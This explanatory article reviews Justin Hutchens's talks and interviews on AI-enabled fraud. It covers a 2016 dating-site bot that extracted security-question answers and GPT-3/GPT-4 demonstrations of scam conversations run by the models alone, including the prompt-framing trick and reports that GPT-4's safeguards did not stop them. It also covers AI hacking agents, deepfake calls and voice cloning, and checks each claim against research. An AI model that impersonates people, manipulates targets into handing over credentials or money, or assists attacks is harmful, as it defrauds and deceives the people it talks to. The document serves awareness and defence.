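# Justin Hutchens's conference talks and podcast interviews on AI-enabled fraud

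## Who Justin Hutchens is and what they argued before the book

Justin Hutchens, who goes by "Hutch", is a security researcher in the United States who studies how criminals can use artificial intelligence to deceive people. Hutchens wrote *The Language of Deception: Weaponizing Next Generation AI*, which Wiley published in December 2023. In podcast interviews and conference talks before and after its release, Hutchens has warned that software can now run a confidence trick from start to finish, on thousands of people at once, without a human operator.

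Social engineering means getting into systems or accounts by manipulating the people who have access to them. A pretext is the false identity and story that a social engineer presents to the target. For example, a caller might claim to work for the help desk and need a password to finish an update. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually an email sent to many people in the hope that a few will click a link or type in a password. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text to predict what comes next, which lets it hold a conversation.

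The speaker biography for Hutchens's 2016 conference talk, *OkStupid and Plenty of Phish*, lists five years in the US Air Force, working on cyber warfare, threat intelligence and the management of software weaknesses. Hutchens then became a consultant, and much of the work was penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems and report how they did it. The biography also mentions "violating terms of service for over a decade" with home-made web bots. By April 2023, Hutchens was director of security research and development at the firm Set Solutions and taught cybersecurity for the University of Texas at Austin, according to the notes to the ITSPmagazine podcast interview *Ethical Dilemmas in the Age of AI* (2023). Hutchens's interest in machine learning began with an attempt to beat the financial markets, which taught Hutchens a lot but made very little money.

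A year later Hutchens was innovation principal at Trace3, the technology consultancy that Set Solutions belongs to. In *Adversarial AI’s Advance* (2024), an episode of the security company CyberArk's podcast, Hutchens described the work as following where venture capital goes in business technology and then showing customers products they did not know existed. The job is relevant to how listeners weigh Hutchens's warnings, because Trace3 advises companies on new technology.

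### The dating-site experiment

In *The Language of Deception*, an ITSPmagazine podcast interview about the book from December 2023, Hutchens told a story connected to an interest in social engineering. In 2004 Hutchens was in the last year of high school and proud of having an account on Gmail, which was new and open by invitation only. At a party, a girlfriend steered the conversation to childhood pets. The next day Hutchens could not log in. The girlfriend had used the name of Hutchens's first pet, the answer to the account's security question, to reset the password. Hutchens drew the lesson that the people with access to a system remain its greatest weakness, however good the technical security.

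Years later, Hutchens had the idea of getting a machine to do what the girlfriend had done. Hutchens presented the result on 16 October 2016 at ToorCon, a security conference in San Diego, in a 20-minute talk whose title punned on the dating sites OkCupid and Plenty of Fish. In interviews around the book, Hutchens says the talk was about ten years earlier, but the conference record shows it was seven. Hutchens may be counting from the start of the research, which CyberArk's host, David Puner, dates to 2014.

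The bots tried to get the answers to account-recovery questions. At the time, many services let users who had forgotten a password back in if they could give a personal fact, such as a pet's name, a childhood street or a school mascot. Few asked for multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. Such questions sound odd from a stranger, but Hutchens told a live audience in Glanden's *BCP LIVE @ Lone Star Cyber Circus* (2023) that people ask them when getting to know each other on a dating site.

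The system first identified the person behind a dating profile and their employer. A chatbot then started a conversation, made small talk and asked a recovery question at a random point. Many bots did this at once. They were crude even by the standards of the day and mostly matched incoming messages against rules. On the podcast BarCode, Hutchens compared them to Cleverbot, an older web chatbot, and conceded that any long exchange would have revealed they were bots.

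In the 2016 abstract the goals are broader than in the interviews, and include spreading malware and getting into company networks through staff who use dating sites. There is no success rate in it. The figures all come from interviews at least six years later, and they wobble:

| Interview | Success rate as Hutchens put it |
|---|---|
| ITSPmagazine, April 2023 | "less than 10%" |
| ITSPmagazine, December 2023 | "about 5 percent" |
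| BarCode, February 2024 | "about 5%", in chats of 10 to 20 exchanges |
| CyberArk, April 2024 | "less than five percent" |

A rate slightly under 5 percent would fit all four figures, though they read more like rough figures recalled from memory than measurements. Hutchens mentions having released a research paper on the system, so a proper count may exist, but in the interviews he gives the percentages without one and doesn't say whether people's answers were true.

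If the success rate is 5 percent, 2,000 conversations yield 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 disclosures. Hutchens often says that thousands of conversations a day would bring in "hundreds" of credentials. At 5 percent, the bots need 4,000 conversations to get two hundred. At 3 percent, which also counts as "less than five", 2,000 conversations yield 60 disclosures, and at just under 10 percent they yield almost 200. The argument holds across this roughly threefold range because an extra conversation costs the operator next to nothing.

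A disclosed answer is not yet a stolen account, but Hutchens's wording shifts from one to the other. In December 2023 Hutchens described the result as "hundreds of possible credentials", and by April 2024 as "potentially hundreds of compromised accounts". To take over an account, the attacker has to know which service the person uses and under what name. The service has to ask that particular question, the answer has to match what the person typed in perhaps years earlier, and there can be no second check. If one answer in ten met all these conditions (an invented figure, as Hutchens offers none), the 100 disclosures would yield ten accounts. Hutchens does point out in the later interviews that multi-factor authentication was much rarer at the time, which in effect concedes that this exact attack would be less effective now.

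Hutchens has given two explanations for why people fell for such poor bots. The first, from the Texas panel, is that some people are easier to fool than others. Hutchens brought up the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether a person conversing with it in writing can tell it from a human, and said Turing had thought about the complexity of the machine but never about the complexity of the person on the other side. The second, kinder explanation, which Hutchens called the likelier one in the December interview, is that people on a dating site want to believe they have made a connection. The second seems better, since everyone there has already decided to talk to strangers, but the experiment had no comparison group outside dating that could separate the two.

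In the same interview, Hutchens said that experimenting on thousands of people on those sites without their consent was, in hindsight, "probably not the right thing to do". When GPT-3, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, made far better bots possible, Hutchens built scam demonstrations with it but did not test them on strangers. That was surely the right decision, but it means that Hutchens's only success rate against unsuspecting people comes from the weakest system, and the evidence for what stronger systems can do has to come from demonstrations.

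### Effective, but slow

Hutchens has explained the reasoning behind the experiment in much the same way ever since, most clearly to CyberArk. An attacker can get into a system by hacking the technology or by manipulating someone who already has access (social engineering). Social engineering usually works better, because the strength of the technical defences hardly matters once an insider has let the attacker in. But it does not scale, because a social engineer has to build rapport with one person at a time and wait for trust to grow, while a script can send hundreds of thousands of packets to hundreds of servers in seconds. A machine that could hold these conversations would remove that limit.

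This argument is strong because the bot needs so little skill. A gifted con artist who talked to ten people a day and fooled half of them would have five victims. A bot that fooled one person in twenty would match that with 100 conversations, and with 2,000 it would have twenty times as many victims. It doesn't have to be a good liar, as long as it doesn't run out of people to talk to and the dating site doesn't remove it first. Hutchens says less about those two conditions than about the bots, although the ToorCon abstract lists ways of reducing suspicion among its topics.

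Hutchens bases the claim that social engineering works better on experience from penetration tests and on what the trade generally believes, and gives no figures. Social engineering is strong because the conversation adapts to the person. Mass email lacks this, so the fact that a phishing email can reach a million people doesn't show that social engineering scaled long ago. Researchers at the French institute EURECOM had already drawn this distinction in a set of workshop slides, *Honeybot Your Man in the Middle for Automated Social Engineering* (2010). They wrote that users easily spot spam, which scales well, while a fraudster who chats with victims is hard to spot but "does not scale". The slides also cite a chatbot from 2009 that 80 percent of users had identified after three messages.

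The scalability argument was at least six years old when Hutchens took it to ToorCon. EURECOM had avoided relying on poor chatbots by having humans do the talking. Its software relayed messages between two people, each of whom believed they were chatting with the other, and altered the conversation on the way. In the paper behind the slides, Lauinger, Pankakoski and colleagues reported that up to 76.1 percent of targets clicked a link sent this way. That figure is not directly comparable with Hutchens's 5 percent, because clicking a link is a smaller step than giving away a personal fact. Still, people went along readily when the conversation was human, and the gap suggests that the bottleneck was the quality of the conversation, which large language models have since improved.

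### The starting point in April 2023

On 25 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Hutchens presented the argument at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, a large annual meeting of the security industry. The talk's title, "CatPhish Automation", combines phishing with catfishing, the practice of luring someone with a fake identity online. Hutchens writes in the abstract that malicious bots are not new to the internet but that their sophistication has changed sharply. A course catalogue lists the talk as 50 minutes long, and the conference offers a recording with its free membership.

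The ITSPmagazine interview, recorded shortly before the conference, is more detailed and survives in a machine-made transcript. Hutchens told the hosts that then-current language models could serve as "fully autonomous social engineering systems". Once told whom to impersonate, whom it is talking to and what goal to pursue, such a system can build rapport much as a person would. Hutchens had only written channels in mind: text messages, email, social networks and workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. Hutchens did not mention voice cloning or deepfakes, which would soon take up much of the public discussion. Voice cloning produces speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that pass for a real person or event.

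Hutchens also described the danger as mostly in the future, promising an audience at RSA a look at a "somewhat dystopian future" and at what attackers would be capable of "when they begin to weaponize" the models. Hutchens gave no dates, and mentioned only briefly, in the last minute of the interview, that nation states were already playing with the technology. Hutchens said that milestones in AI had once come decades apart, then years, and now months or even weeks. But Hutchens thought people expected too much of the models, which predict the next piece of a text and are extremely capable in one narrow area. Hutchens did not share the belief that machines as able as humans in every respect were just around the corner.

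Hutchens had little to offer yet on defence. They mainly hoped the talk would get organizations to start thinking about the problem, doubted that software could reliably recognize AI-written text, and advised companies that used language models themselves to have a human check the output. Hutchens argued that even if a model makes things up only one or two percent of the time, that is too often for a business to leave it unsupervised. On the same day, Hutchens led a second RSA session, an informal group discussion about the ethics of rapid AI development, including lost jobs and mental health. Hutchens said they did not have the answers to those ethical questions.

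### Later appearances

Hutchens's later appearances on these subjects include:

- 2023, before the book: Farnum and Van Ryder, in *Researching AI Before it was Cool with Justin “Hutch” Hutchens*, a podcast of the Houston security conference HOU.SEC.CON. Show notes only.
- 7 December 2023: the live panel in Grapevine, Texas, that Glanden published a week later. Machine-made transcript, with most digits missing.
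- December 2023, within about a week of the book's release: the second ITSPmagazine interview. Machine-made transcript.
- 20 December 2023 (release date): Phillip Wylie Show's *Justin "Hutch" Hutchens* (2023), 44 minutes. Show notes with three short quotations.
- 12 February 2024 (release date): BarCode's *Hutch* (2024), a longer conversation with Glanden. Machine-made transcript.
- 17 April 2024: the CyberArk interview. Transcript.
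- 2024: a talk at HOU.SEC.CON. Video recording.
- 2025: the Rocky Mountain Information Security Conference. A speaker page, *Justin Hutchens*, with a biography and no abstract.
- Undated, after the 2024 talk: CYBR.HAK.CAST's *Slop Squatting with Justin “Hutch” Hutchens*, on AI-driven attacks and automated social engineering. Show notes only.

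## Interviews on the book, late 2023 to early 2024: scams run by chatbots

By the time *The Language of Deception* came out, Hutchens had far better software to talk about than the dating-site bots. The ITSPmagazine interview about the book is undated, but Hutchens tells the host, Sean Martin, that the book came out "this past week". A German bookseller gives the publication date as 12 December 2023, and ITSPmagazine's episode list up to 4 December does not include the interview, so the two probably spoke in mid-December. The Phillip Wylie Show and BarCode interviews followed over the next two months.

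### The three demonstrations

Hutchens gave the fullest account on BarCode. He used OpenAI's models to build three systems that could each run a scam conversation alone. Each system received a pretext, an objective and some facts about the target. A program could collect those facts from a social media profile, much as a human scammer would before writing.

| Role | Story | Request |
|---|---|---|
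| Help-desk worker | A critical update is due on the target's account | The password |
| Social Security official | Someone has stolen the target's Social Security number, so the target qualifies for free credit monitoring | Personal details to "confirm", including the number |
| Employee of a supplier | The supplier has had trouble with its bank account | A change to the bank details for payments |

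The supplier scam is business email compromise, a fraud in which someone posing as a colleague or supplier gets a company to redirect a payment. The other two scams are meant to get information that a criminal can use or sell later.

Hutchens was impressed that the models used con artists' techniques without being told to. They appealed to authority, for instance by telling the target that management wanted something done and that there would be trouble if it didn't happen. They built rapport by being friendly. They also relied on reciprocity, the feeling that a kindness deserves one in return, by being nice before asking for a favor. Hutchens concluded that these skills are already "baked into" large language models.

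That is plausible, since the text that the models learn from includes many examples of persuasion and quite a few descriptions of scams. But the pretext also explains some of the behavior. A help-desk worker dealing with an overdue update and a reluctant colleague would probably mention the boss anyway, even without a special gift for manipulation. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, because either way someone who knows nothing about the psychology of persuasion gets a system that applies it.

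Hutchens started this work with GPT-3, before ChatGPT existed, and found the later models much easier to turn into scammers. GPT-3 had no separate place for instructions and only continued the text it received, so Hutchens had to invent the start of a conversation in which the help-desk worker was already asking for a password. The model then continued in that role, and the victim never saw the invented part. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, developers could describe the role and the goal in an instruction that applied to the whole conversation. Hutchens told BarCode that this made things "exponentially easier" for criminals, and that GPT-4's safeguards had not prevented the demonstrations.

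"Exponentially" is too strong. An attacker has to write the invented opening only once for each type of scam, so the new instructions would have saved a criminal planning thousands of conversations an afternoon or two. They mattered more to people who could not have worked out the trick themselves.

### How well the scams worked

Nobody knows how often Hutchens's GPT-3 systems would have succeeded, because he did not try them on the public. On BarCode, he went straight from the old bots' 5 percent success rate to the much greater ability of modern models. A listener could easily conclude that the newer systems also had a measured success rate, but none of the interviews gives one.

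The book's technical appendices describe the testing. In *LLM Pretext Engineering*, an appendix on O'Reilly's site, the scam systems run on a version of GPT-3.5 and talk to a "simulated target", with sample replies typed in for the demonstration. Such a transcript is good evidence that the model can stay in character and keep steering the conversation towards the password, but it doesn't show how often real employees would give one up, because whoever wrote the replies knew what the conversation was for.

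Another appendix, *Attack Optimization with Monte Carlo Simulations*, describes a simulation with no real people. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a process that involves chance many times and counts the outcomes. Here a language model plays both the scammer and the victim, and an attacker could rewrite the instructions for each to try out approaches on a certain type of person before contacting anyone real. But how gullible the artificial victim is depends on its instructions. If it gives in 40 times out of 100, the cause may be a clever pitch or a single word in the description of the victim. Comparing two pitches on the same victim makes more sense, though the better one may only be better at fooling language models.

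Later research also lacks the success rate missing from Hutchens's demonstrations. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn* (2025) describes more than 1,000 simulated conversations between AI attackers and AI victims with different personality traits. The simulations are useful for their purpose, which is to understand which traits make people susceptible and to help detect such attacks, but they can't show how often the attacks would work on real people.

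*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tests single spear phishing emails, which are tailored to one person, on human subjects. It uses "fully automated" to mean that the AI gathers the information, writes the email and improves the delivery without human help. In an earlier experiment of this type with 101 recruited participants, 12 percent clicked the link in ordinary scam emails, compared with 54 percent for both emails by human experts and fully automated ones. Hutchens's argument doesn't require AI to match human experts, as it did here, but clicking a link is a much smaller step than handing over a Social Security number.

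Gressel and colleagues came closer to Hutchens's scenario in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams. Participants chatted for a week without knowing which of their partners was an AI. When the AI eventually made a request, 46 percent complied, compared with 18 percent for the human operators. The trial was small, so the exact gap may not hold up, but the result supports Hutchens, whose systems were never tested this way.

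### Does it matter whether the scammer is human?

On ITSPmagazine, Martin asked Hutchens whether customers asked for a credit card number in a customer service chat should care if a person or a machine is asking. Hutchens conceded that it makes no difference in a single case, because the customer should be suspicious either way. It does matter across society, because fraud by conversation needs people to do the talking, and only a limited number are willing. Hutchens said the gangs often exploit people in poor countries who have few other choices. Software removes the need for an accomplice, so anyone who can pay for the computing "can scale that infinitely".

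The premise about scarce labor has good support. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office estimated that gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Criminals would have little reason to traffic and guard workers if volunteers were easy to find. Gressel and colleagues also found that 87 percent of the labor in romance-scam operations was the kind of routine conversation a language model could take over. But the UN figures also show that gangs were using forced labor to run fraud on a very large scale long before chatbots were any good.

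"Infinitely" is the weak part of the argument, because talking is only one step in a fraud and the slowest step limits the whole. Suppose a gang has ten people who each hold 50 conversations a day, and 5 percent of the targets agree to pay. That makes 25 payments a day, but the gang's money mules, people who let criminals pass money through their bank accounts, can handle only 20. If the gang replaces its ten talkers with software that holds 5,000 conversations a day, 250 targets agree to pay, but the mules still handle 20 payments. The gang saves on wages but takes in no more money. With enough mules for 200 payments, its income would rise tenfold. These figures are invented, but they show why cheap conversation could increase fraud by anything from a little to a lot, depending on what else is in short supply.

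The mules matter less for two of the three demonstrations, which collect passwords and identity details rather than payments. In the supplier scam, one successful conversation may be worth more than hundreds of small ones, so volume matters less. All three are limited by the difficulty of reaching victims, because messaging services close accounts that write to thousands of strangers, and most people ignore messages from strangers anyway. A quotation in the show notes to the Phillip Wylie Show suggests one way round this. Hutchens imagines a scam conversation on LinkedIn or, if the attackers have already got into a company's network, on Teams or Slack. A message on the company's Teams or Slack appears to come from a colleague, so few people hesitate to answer it, but breaking into the network first takes a different kind of effort.

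Hutchens described an older project to ITSPmagazine as another example of social engineering at scale. It had a similar limit, because an attacker needed physical access to every device. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some hospitals gave patients Amazon's Alexa devices as an alternative to the nurse call button. Hutchens and colleagues found that someone with less than a minute of access to a device could replace the software that handled the conversation. A patient who asked for medicine would then hear a request for their name and Social Security number, supposedly to verify their identity, and the device would send the answers to the attacker.

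The FBI's figures show that AI fraud is already a serious crime, but not how far it can grow. For 2025, the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million. That was about 4 percent of the almost $21 billion lost across roughly a million complaints of all kinds that year. The true share could be much larger, since a victim who takes a chatbot for a person has no reason to mention AI. But the category also includes faked videos and cloned voices, and some of the criminals behind them will have done the talking themselves. Hutchens was right about the direction, and criminals had strong reasons to automate in the mid-2020s, but the number of scams will depend on banks and messaging companies as well as on the price of computing.

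### Natural Turing tests

Hutchens uses the term "natural Turing test" for an everyday exchange in which a person must work out whether the other party is human, usually without any warning. In Turing's imitation game, by contrast, the judge knows that a test is taking place. Hutchens told ITSPmagazine that people should at least consider whether a stranger might be a machine, though he did not think they should assume that every stranger is one.

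Hutchens expected this to cause social harm. Having already stopped answering calls from unknown numbers because so many were scams, Hutchens predicted that people would come to treat messages the same way. They would deal only with people they knew and miss the chance to meet anyone else. This seems right, and the harm falls mostly on honest strangers, who can't prove their honesty in a first message.

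Hutchens's own answer to Martin implies, though, that the natural Turing test is the wrong test for fraud. Many machines are legitimate customer service bots and many scammers are human, so a customer who correctly spots a machine still doesn't know whether to give it a card number. A better warning sign is what the other party wants from the customer.

To show how common machines had become, Hutchens cited the annual bot report by Imperva, a security company, and said there was "significantly more bot traffic than human traffic" on the internet, but admitted to not remembering the exact statistics. Imperva's 2023 report put bots at 47.4 percent of web traffic in 2022, slightly less than humans. Bots reached 49.6 percent in 2023 and did not pass half until 2024, when they reached 51 percent. Bot traffic is also a poor measure of how often bots talk to people, because it includes search engines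 indexing pages and programs copying prices. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, sponsored the episode.

### Gabon and the Pentagon

Hutchens also worried about a wider loss of trust, and gave ITSPmagazine two examples. One was a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread on Twitter and, in Hutchens's words, caused a "significant dive" in the stock market. The image appeared in May 2023, about seven months before the interview, though Hutchens remembered it as "a year or two ago." The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes once officials had denied the story. Still, the example shows that a single false picture can move prices before anyone checks it, which is enough for someone betting on the fall to profit.

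The video at the center of the Gabon case was probably real. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. When he reappeared in a New Year's address, looking stiff and speaking with difficulty, a rumor spread that the video was a deepfake and that he was dead or incapacitated. Soldiers attempted a coup on 7 January 2019, but it failed within hours. Hutchens concluded that the insurrection happened because people knew deepfakes were possible, not because anyone had made one.

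Hutchens was right that once people know fakes exist, they can dismiss real evidence, and he thought they would then fall back on whatever they already believed. But he overstated the deepfake rumor's role in the coup. The soldiers announced on the radio that the address had strengthened their doubts about Bongo's ability to serve as president. A viewer who believed the video was real could have had the same doubts, since it showed a very sick man. The rumor may have added to the tension, but there is no good evidence that the soldiers would not have attempted the coup without it.

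### A signature on everything

At the end of the interview, Martin asked whether people could ever have a reliable source of truth. Hutchens thought the technology industry was taking the wrong approach to content provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from. Companies were labeling AI-made images, but anyone who wanted to deceive could remove the labels, so an unlabeled image might be either a real photograph or a fake.

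Hutchens proposed reversing this by having every camera, phone and editing program sign what it produces. He based the idea on the system that secures websites, in which an independent certificate authority confirms that a site's operator controls its address and signs a certificate saying so, and the visitor's browser checks the signature. If nearly all legitimate media carried such a signature, a missing one would be a warning, and a faker would gain nothing by removing it. The scheme depends on nearly everyone taking part, because as long as most real photographs are unsigned, a missing signature doesn't help a viewer identify a fake.

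Hutchens then objected to the plan. A certificate authority keeps its signing key, the secret number used to make its signatures, on servers that outsiders can't reach. A phone that signs photographs also has to hold a key, but the phone is in its owner's hands, and an owner who managed to extract the key could sign anything. Hutchens had no solution to this. He did not mention a cruder problem, which is that even a perfectly secure phone will put a valid signature on a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

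Hutchens was a little unfair to the existing efforts. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, designed the main standard, Content Credentials, for real photographs as well as AI images. In October 2023, two months before the interview, Leica released a camera that signs its pictures. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches credentials to every photo from its camera app and keeps the key in a security chip, the usual answer to Hutchens's objection. That same year, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an image it had not taken, without extracting any key, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. As of December 2026, the standard is in use but far from universal. From 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the provenance data attached to files, and from 2028 it will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer signing.

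Universal signing would have helped with the Pentagon picture, and perhaps in Gabon. It would not help against the three scams that Hutchens built, because signatures verify the origin of a file and these scams consist entirely of typed messages.

### The forecast about hacking

The book's other main cyber risk, besides manipulation, was that language models would break into computers by themselves. In Hutchens's demonstration, GPT-4 was given a target and a computer with standard hacking tools, and it chose each command based on the result of the last. On BarCode in February 2024, Hutchens rated it about equal to a proficient "script kiddie", a novice who relies on other people's tools. He said fully automated attackers on the level of state hacking groups were "a very real consideration" within two to three years, or between February 2026 and February 2027. In November 2025 Anthropic reported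 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made the important decisions. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a criminal working alone, based on more than 200 logs of sessions with Google's Gemini. The criminal moved a running botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to a new control system in six minutes while doing 11 percent of the work, and also used the AI to plan a telephone fraud against elderly people in the United States and Canada. Hutchens was therefore about right on the machines' skill, and if anything his timeline was a little too long. His prediction of full automation fits less well, since in both cases a person still decided what to attack.

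## Spring 2024: cloned voices and deepfake video calls

In the December 2023 interview with ITSPmagazine, Hutchens also said that "five years from now" (around the end of 2028), people might talk on a video call with someone who looked human, spoke with natural intonation and reacted to the conversation, even though nobody was on the other end.

Four months later, Hutchens described the danger as much closer. In the CyberArk interview, released on 17 April 2024, he said the voice on the phone might soon belong to a machine, and cited an employee in Hong Kong who had sent criminals $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. He said generated video "is not there yet", but expected it to get there "very soon".

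### The Hong Kong call

The victim worked in the finance department of the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*, in the South China Morning Post, dates the first contact to mid-January 2024, when the employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing, but *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) recounts that those doubts gave way once the other people on a video call looked and sounded like familiar colleagues. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the employee was invited to an encrypted meeting with four to six staff. The supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, then ended it in a hurry.

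The criminals then continued by instant message, according to *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024. The employee authorized payments to five local bank accounts. Hong Kong Free Press reported in *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) that about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) had gone out in 15 transfers by the time police heard of the fraud on 29 January.

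The same report, published ten weeks before the CyberArk episode, quotes police as saying that the videos were prerecorded and did not interact with the victim. Hutchens left this out. He brought up the case right after describing a phone call with a system "configured to try to exploit you", so a listener would naturally assume that the fake colleagues could answer questions. The meeting may have ended abruptly because they couldn't.

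The case shows that a faked video can overcome an employee's suspicion even when the sum is very large. In the police account, AI supplied the faces and voices, but the fraudsters themselves ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions, so the case is not evidence of fully automated fraud. The method also doesn't scale in the way that worried Hutchens about chatbots, because someone has to make new videos for each company. It worked again in May 2024, when a fraudster played altered footage to an employee of another multinational during a nearly 30-minute call and got almost HK$4 million. Hong Kong police recorded three deepfake fraud cases from 2023 to the end of May 2024.

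### How software copies a voice

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) outlines how voice cloning works. One neural network, the encoder, reduces a recording to a numerical description of what is distinctive about the voice. A second network, the decoder, produces new speech that fits the description. The decoder can start from typed text, which a language model can write, so no human has to speak. It can also start from a recording of a human con artist talking, in which case the software only changes the voice.

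The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026) reports that a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice. Arshad cites tests by the security company McAfee in which three seconds gave an "85% match" to the speaker. That figure measures how similar the voices are, not how many listeners would believe the clone.

Cloning is also cheap. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes the robocall that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire in January 2024. The magician who made the audio received $150 and used ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning from $5 a month. When Consumer Reports tested six cloning products in 2025, four only required users to tick a box saying they had the right to copy the voice.

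Research supports what Hutchens said about automated phone calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes ViKing, a research system that connects a language model to synthetic speech and a telephone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing got sensitive information out of people at "substantial rates".

### Why chatbots build rapport

Hutchens gave CyberArk two technical reasons why language models are good at winning people over. One was attention, the mechanism by which a model calculates how much each word matters to every other word. He said this lets the models detect subtle things that a person would overlook.

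A chatbot like ChatGPT processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and weighs each against the tokens before it. This process, called attention, helps it connect a remark about a sick mother with a question twenty messages later. Because the chatbot performs the same calculation on a tax form, attention can explain why it mentions the mother again, but not why it does so kindly.

His other reason, that models are trained on human approval, is better. People judge a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. If they prefer warm, attentive answers, the model will produce more of them, for scammers as well as everyone else. Hutchens called this a "double-edged sword", though he didn't mention that developers use the same kind of training to make models refuse to help with fraud.

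The original GPT-3 was not trained for approval, yet Hutchens told ITSPmagazine he was "blown away" by its conversation. So approval can't fully explain the models' conversational skill either. Much of it must come from the text they were trained on, as must the con artists' techniques in his demonstrations.

### Spelling mistakes and odd fingers

When CyberArk's host asked what people should look out for, Hutchens said the old telltale signs were gone. Scam emails were no longer necessarily full of spelling and grammar mistakes. Contorted fingers had given away AI-made pictures only about a year earlier, but the best systems now produced images "nearly indistinguishable from reality". He advised people to consider where a message came from and what it was trying to achieve.

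The reasoning is sound, because such signs are software faults that developers are trying to remove. Someone who has learned to check the fingers may even be worse off a year later if they take a normal hand as proof that a picture is real.

Research on faces and voices largely supports him. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of realistic fake face images and reports that untrained people often did little better than guessing. A robotic tone or odd rhythm used to make AI-generated voices fairly easy to detect, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Bhatti and colleagues had 22 people judge 16 short clips from scam calls, half of them AI-generated. Participants listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the scripts included the same filler words for human and AI speakers. On average, participants judged six of the 16 clips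 correctly.

That is worse than guessing, but the experiment was small and had only two human speakers. Reading out someone else's "um" probably sounds unnatural, which could explain why most participants mistook five of the eight human clips for AI.

Live AI-generated video still has telltale signs. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people talked with AI video agents and then reported how long they had taken to realize they were talking to an AI. About 80 percent said within ten seconds, and only 1 percent said they never had. They mentioned the tone of voice, badly matched lips, slow replies and bobbing heads, and some thought the agent looked too perfect. Because the question revealed that the agent was an AI, some people may have exaggerated how quickly they knew. Even so, halfway through Hutchens's five-year window, AI agents could not yet pass convincingly as people on video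 calls. His April 2024 prediction of "very soon" holds up much better for video that people only watch.

### Could almost anybody be fooled?

Asked whether he himself could be fooled, Hutchens said "absolutely", and that "almost anybody could be fooled by this stuff". Several later experiments measured how well people can tell real recordings from fakes:

- Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and asked 300 listeners whether single clips were real or AI-generated.
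- Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested 40 human voices against their clones, each made from about four minutes of speech, with 50 listeners per experiment.
- Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged speech from 138 systems, old and new.
- *DF26* (2026) tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on recent AI-made videos.
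- *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) collected three judgments on each of about 18,000 real and generated videos.

| Experiment | Fakes taken for real | Real recordings taken for fake |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, voices | 39% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and humans only | 58% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with invented AI voices added | 70% | 28% |
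| Müller and Choong, voices | 29% | 36% |
| *DF26*, videos | 47% | 24% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 34% | 23% |

Lavan and colleagues also calculated d′, which measures how well listeners distinguish human voices from fakes, separately from any tendency to call every voice human. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of human voices judged human, F is the share of clones judged human, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that listeners can't tell the two apart. In their first experiment with clones, H was 0.62 and F was 0.58, so d′ was 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.10. With invented AI voices, which don't copy anyone, d′ was 1.30, so imitating a real person made the fakes much more convincing.

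Müller and Choong's players did better partly because many of the 138 systems were old. They recognized only 61 percent of fakes from commercial services, almost the same as in Barrington's experiment. Lavan's listeners had an unusually hard task because the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings. In Barrington's experiment, longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge, so a voice might also be easier to judge on a long phone call if the line is good.

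Hutchens's "almost anybody" fits these results well. Neither age nor native language made much difference in Müller and Choong's game, and self-rated computer experts scored only about four points higher than the rest. Repeated calls also help the scammer. If a listener has a 39 percent chance of believing any one clone, the chance of believing at least one of five is 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92 percent. This assumes that the calls are independent, although someone who catches the first fake will probably be warier of the second.

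Someone can believe a voice is real and still not send money. The participants also knew that some recordings were fake, unlike most people answering a phone, but they had no suspicious request or unknown number to warn them.

A victim also usually hears a copy of someone they know, while these listeners mostly judged strangers. Barrington and colleagues played a real voice and its clone to a separate group of 304 people, who took the two for the same speaker about 80 percent of the time. A mother remembers her daughter's voice better than a stranger would, so she has more to compare a clone with. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants often recognized a familiar voice in its clone, but the clone did not bring back their full impression of the person.

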